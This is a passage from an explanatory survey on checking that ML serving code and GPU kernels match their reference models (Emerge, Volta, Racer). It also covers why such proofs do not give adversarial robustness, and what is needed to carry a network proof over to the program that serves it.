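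Serving systems are harder to check because different people often write the two versions independently. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compared models in Hugging Face's Transformers library with the same models in vLLM, a fast serving system. Their tool, Emerge, runs both versions, finds matching intermediate results, and proposes a rule to explain each match, instead of starting with a list of rules that connect the two. In their GPT-2 example, one version cuts a tensor into pieces 512 columns wide, while the other cuts it into three equal parts. Emerge proposes that the two operations are equivalent, and an SMT solver confirms this for tensors with exactly 1,536 columns.

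Emerge found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new ones that developers confirmed. vLLM computes attention in a single block of GPU code that the solver can't analyse, so Emerge tests the rule for that block on random inputs instead. An "equivalent" result that depends on such a rule means that the tests found no difference.

### GPU kernels

A kernel is a small program that many GPU threads run at the same time. Most of the computation in a language model uses a few dozen operations, but programmers repeatedly rewrite the kernels for these operations to make them faster. Language models now also write some of these kernels. The usual test runs the old and new kernels on random inputs and accepts small differences to allow for rounding.

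Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, compare exact expressions instead. One of their examples is softmax. For four inputs, a simple kernel computes the first output as:

e^x1 / (e^x1 + e^x2 + e^x3 + e^x4)

A faster kernel subtracts the largest input, M, from each exponent to avoid very large numbers:

e^(x1−M) / (e^(x1−M) + e^(x2−M) + e^(x3−M) + e^(x4−M))

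Multiplying the top and bottom by e^M turns the second expression into the first. A tool called Volta proves this kind of equality automatically. It also detects data races, in which the result depends on which thread reaches a memory location first. Volta's developers proved in Agda that if a kernel has no race or deadlock, every order of execution gives the same expression, so Volta needs to check only one. Volta took less than three minutes on each benchmark, including matrix multiplication and attention. It accepts only kernels whose tensor sizes, branches and memory addresses are known in advance.

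Vu and Tan (2026), in *Racer*, applied a similar method to 2,408 kernels from 41 software projects. Their tool, Racer, found 82 bugs, of which 76 were new, and developers have confirmed 41 so far. Four of them illustrate why ordinary tests miss such bugs:

- One kernel should set every value between −0.5 and 0.5 to zero, including the end points, but it leaves the end points unchanged. A random test is very unlikely to include exactly 0.5.
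- Another adds its result to a memory cell that nobody has set to zero. During tests, the cell often happens to contain zero.
- A third writes past the end of its output tensor when the length isn't a multiple of the block size. The test looks only at the tensor itself.
- A fourth has to recover a variance v from a stored number r = 1/√(v + ε). The correct formula is 1/r² − ε, but the kernel adds ε and gets v + 2ε. If v is 1 and ε is 0.00001, the result is 1.00002, which is within the tolerance for rounding errors.

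Vu and Tan estimate that even an ideal version of the usual test could detect only 47 of the 82 bugs. A checking tool from NVIDIA detected 18 of the 82, and Volta detected 9. The comparison favours Racer because it includes only bugs that Racer found.

### Correct code and a fragile network

Suppose a script trains a handwritten-digit classifier, all its tensor shapes match, no test image leaks into training, and a machine-checked proof shows that the gradients are correct. The network can still be as fragile as the ordinary digit classifier that Salman and colleagues tested. That classifier's error rose from about 2% to at least 53% when an attacker could change each image slightly.

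That result doesn't require a bug in the code. The script reduces the loss on the training images, as its author intended, but robustness also concerns altered images that aren't in any data set. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore describe robustness as a property that a network can't learn from data alone. An equivalence proof wouldn't help either, since a correct distributed version of the script could produce an equally fragile network.

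A proof about the weights has a different limitation, because the verifier reads an exported file, usually in the ONNX format, rather than the program that serves the model. Cordeiro and colleagues object that ONNX does not formally define what its operations compute, and that its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence. If the serving program implements an operation differently from the verifier, the proof may not apply to that program.

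A kernel bug can have the same effect. One attention kernel that Vu and Tan examined used the first head for every head, so all heads gave the same output. A similar mistake in the toy network would use h1 for both hidden units, so y could reach 4. The proof of y ≤ 2.5 still holds for the exported network, but the program people use violates that bound.

### What a combined argument needs

Let f be the exported network and g the program that serves it. To transfer a proof from f to g, we need two statements, for some limit δ:

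for all x, P(x) implies that f(x) satisfies Q with a margin of at least δ

for all x, P(x) implies |g(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ

A network verifier can prove the first. The second requires an equivalence proof for the serving code and its kernels, and a limit on rounding errors. For the toy network, δ can be as large as 0.5. The surrounding system must also prepare the network's inputs as P assumes.

A proof about the final weights holds however training produced them, so correct training code isn't on this list. Errors in training can still waste millions of GPU hours and produce a worse model.

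For large models, only parts of the second statement are available. TrainVerify and Scalify assume the kernels are correct, while Volta and Racer check individual kernels, and none of the four bounds the rounding error. The first statement is available mostly for much smaller networks. The largest Llama model in the table has about 3,000 times as many parameters as the largest image classifier in the verification competition. Cordeiro and colleagues list the link between a verified network and its running implementation as a goal the field has not yet reached.
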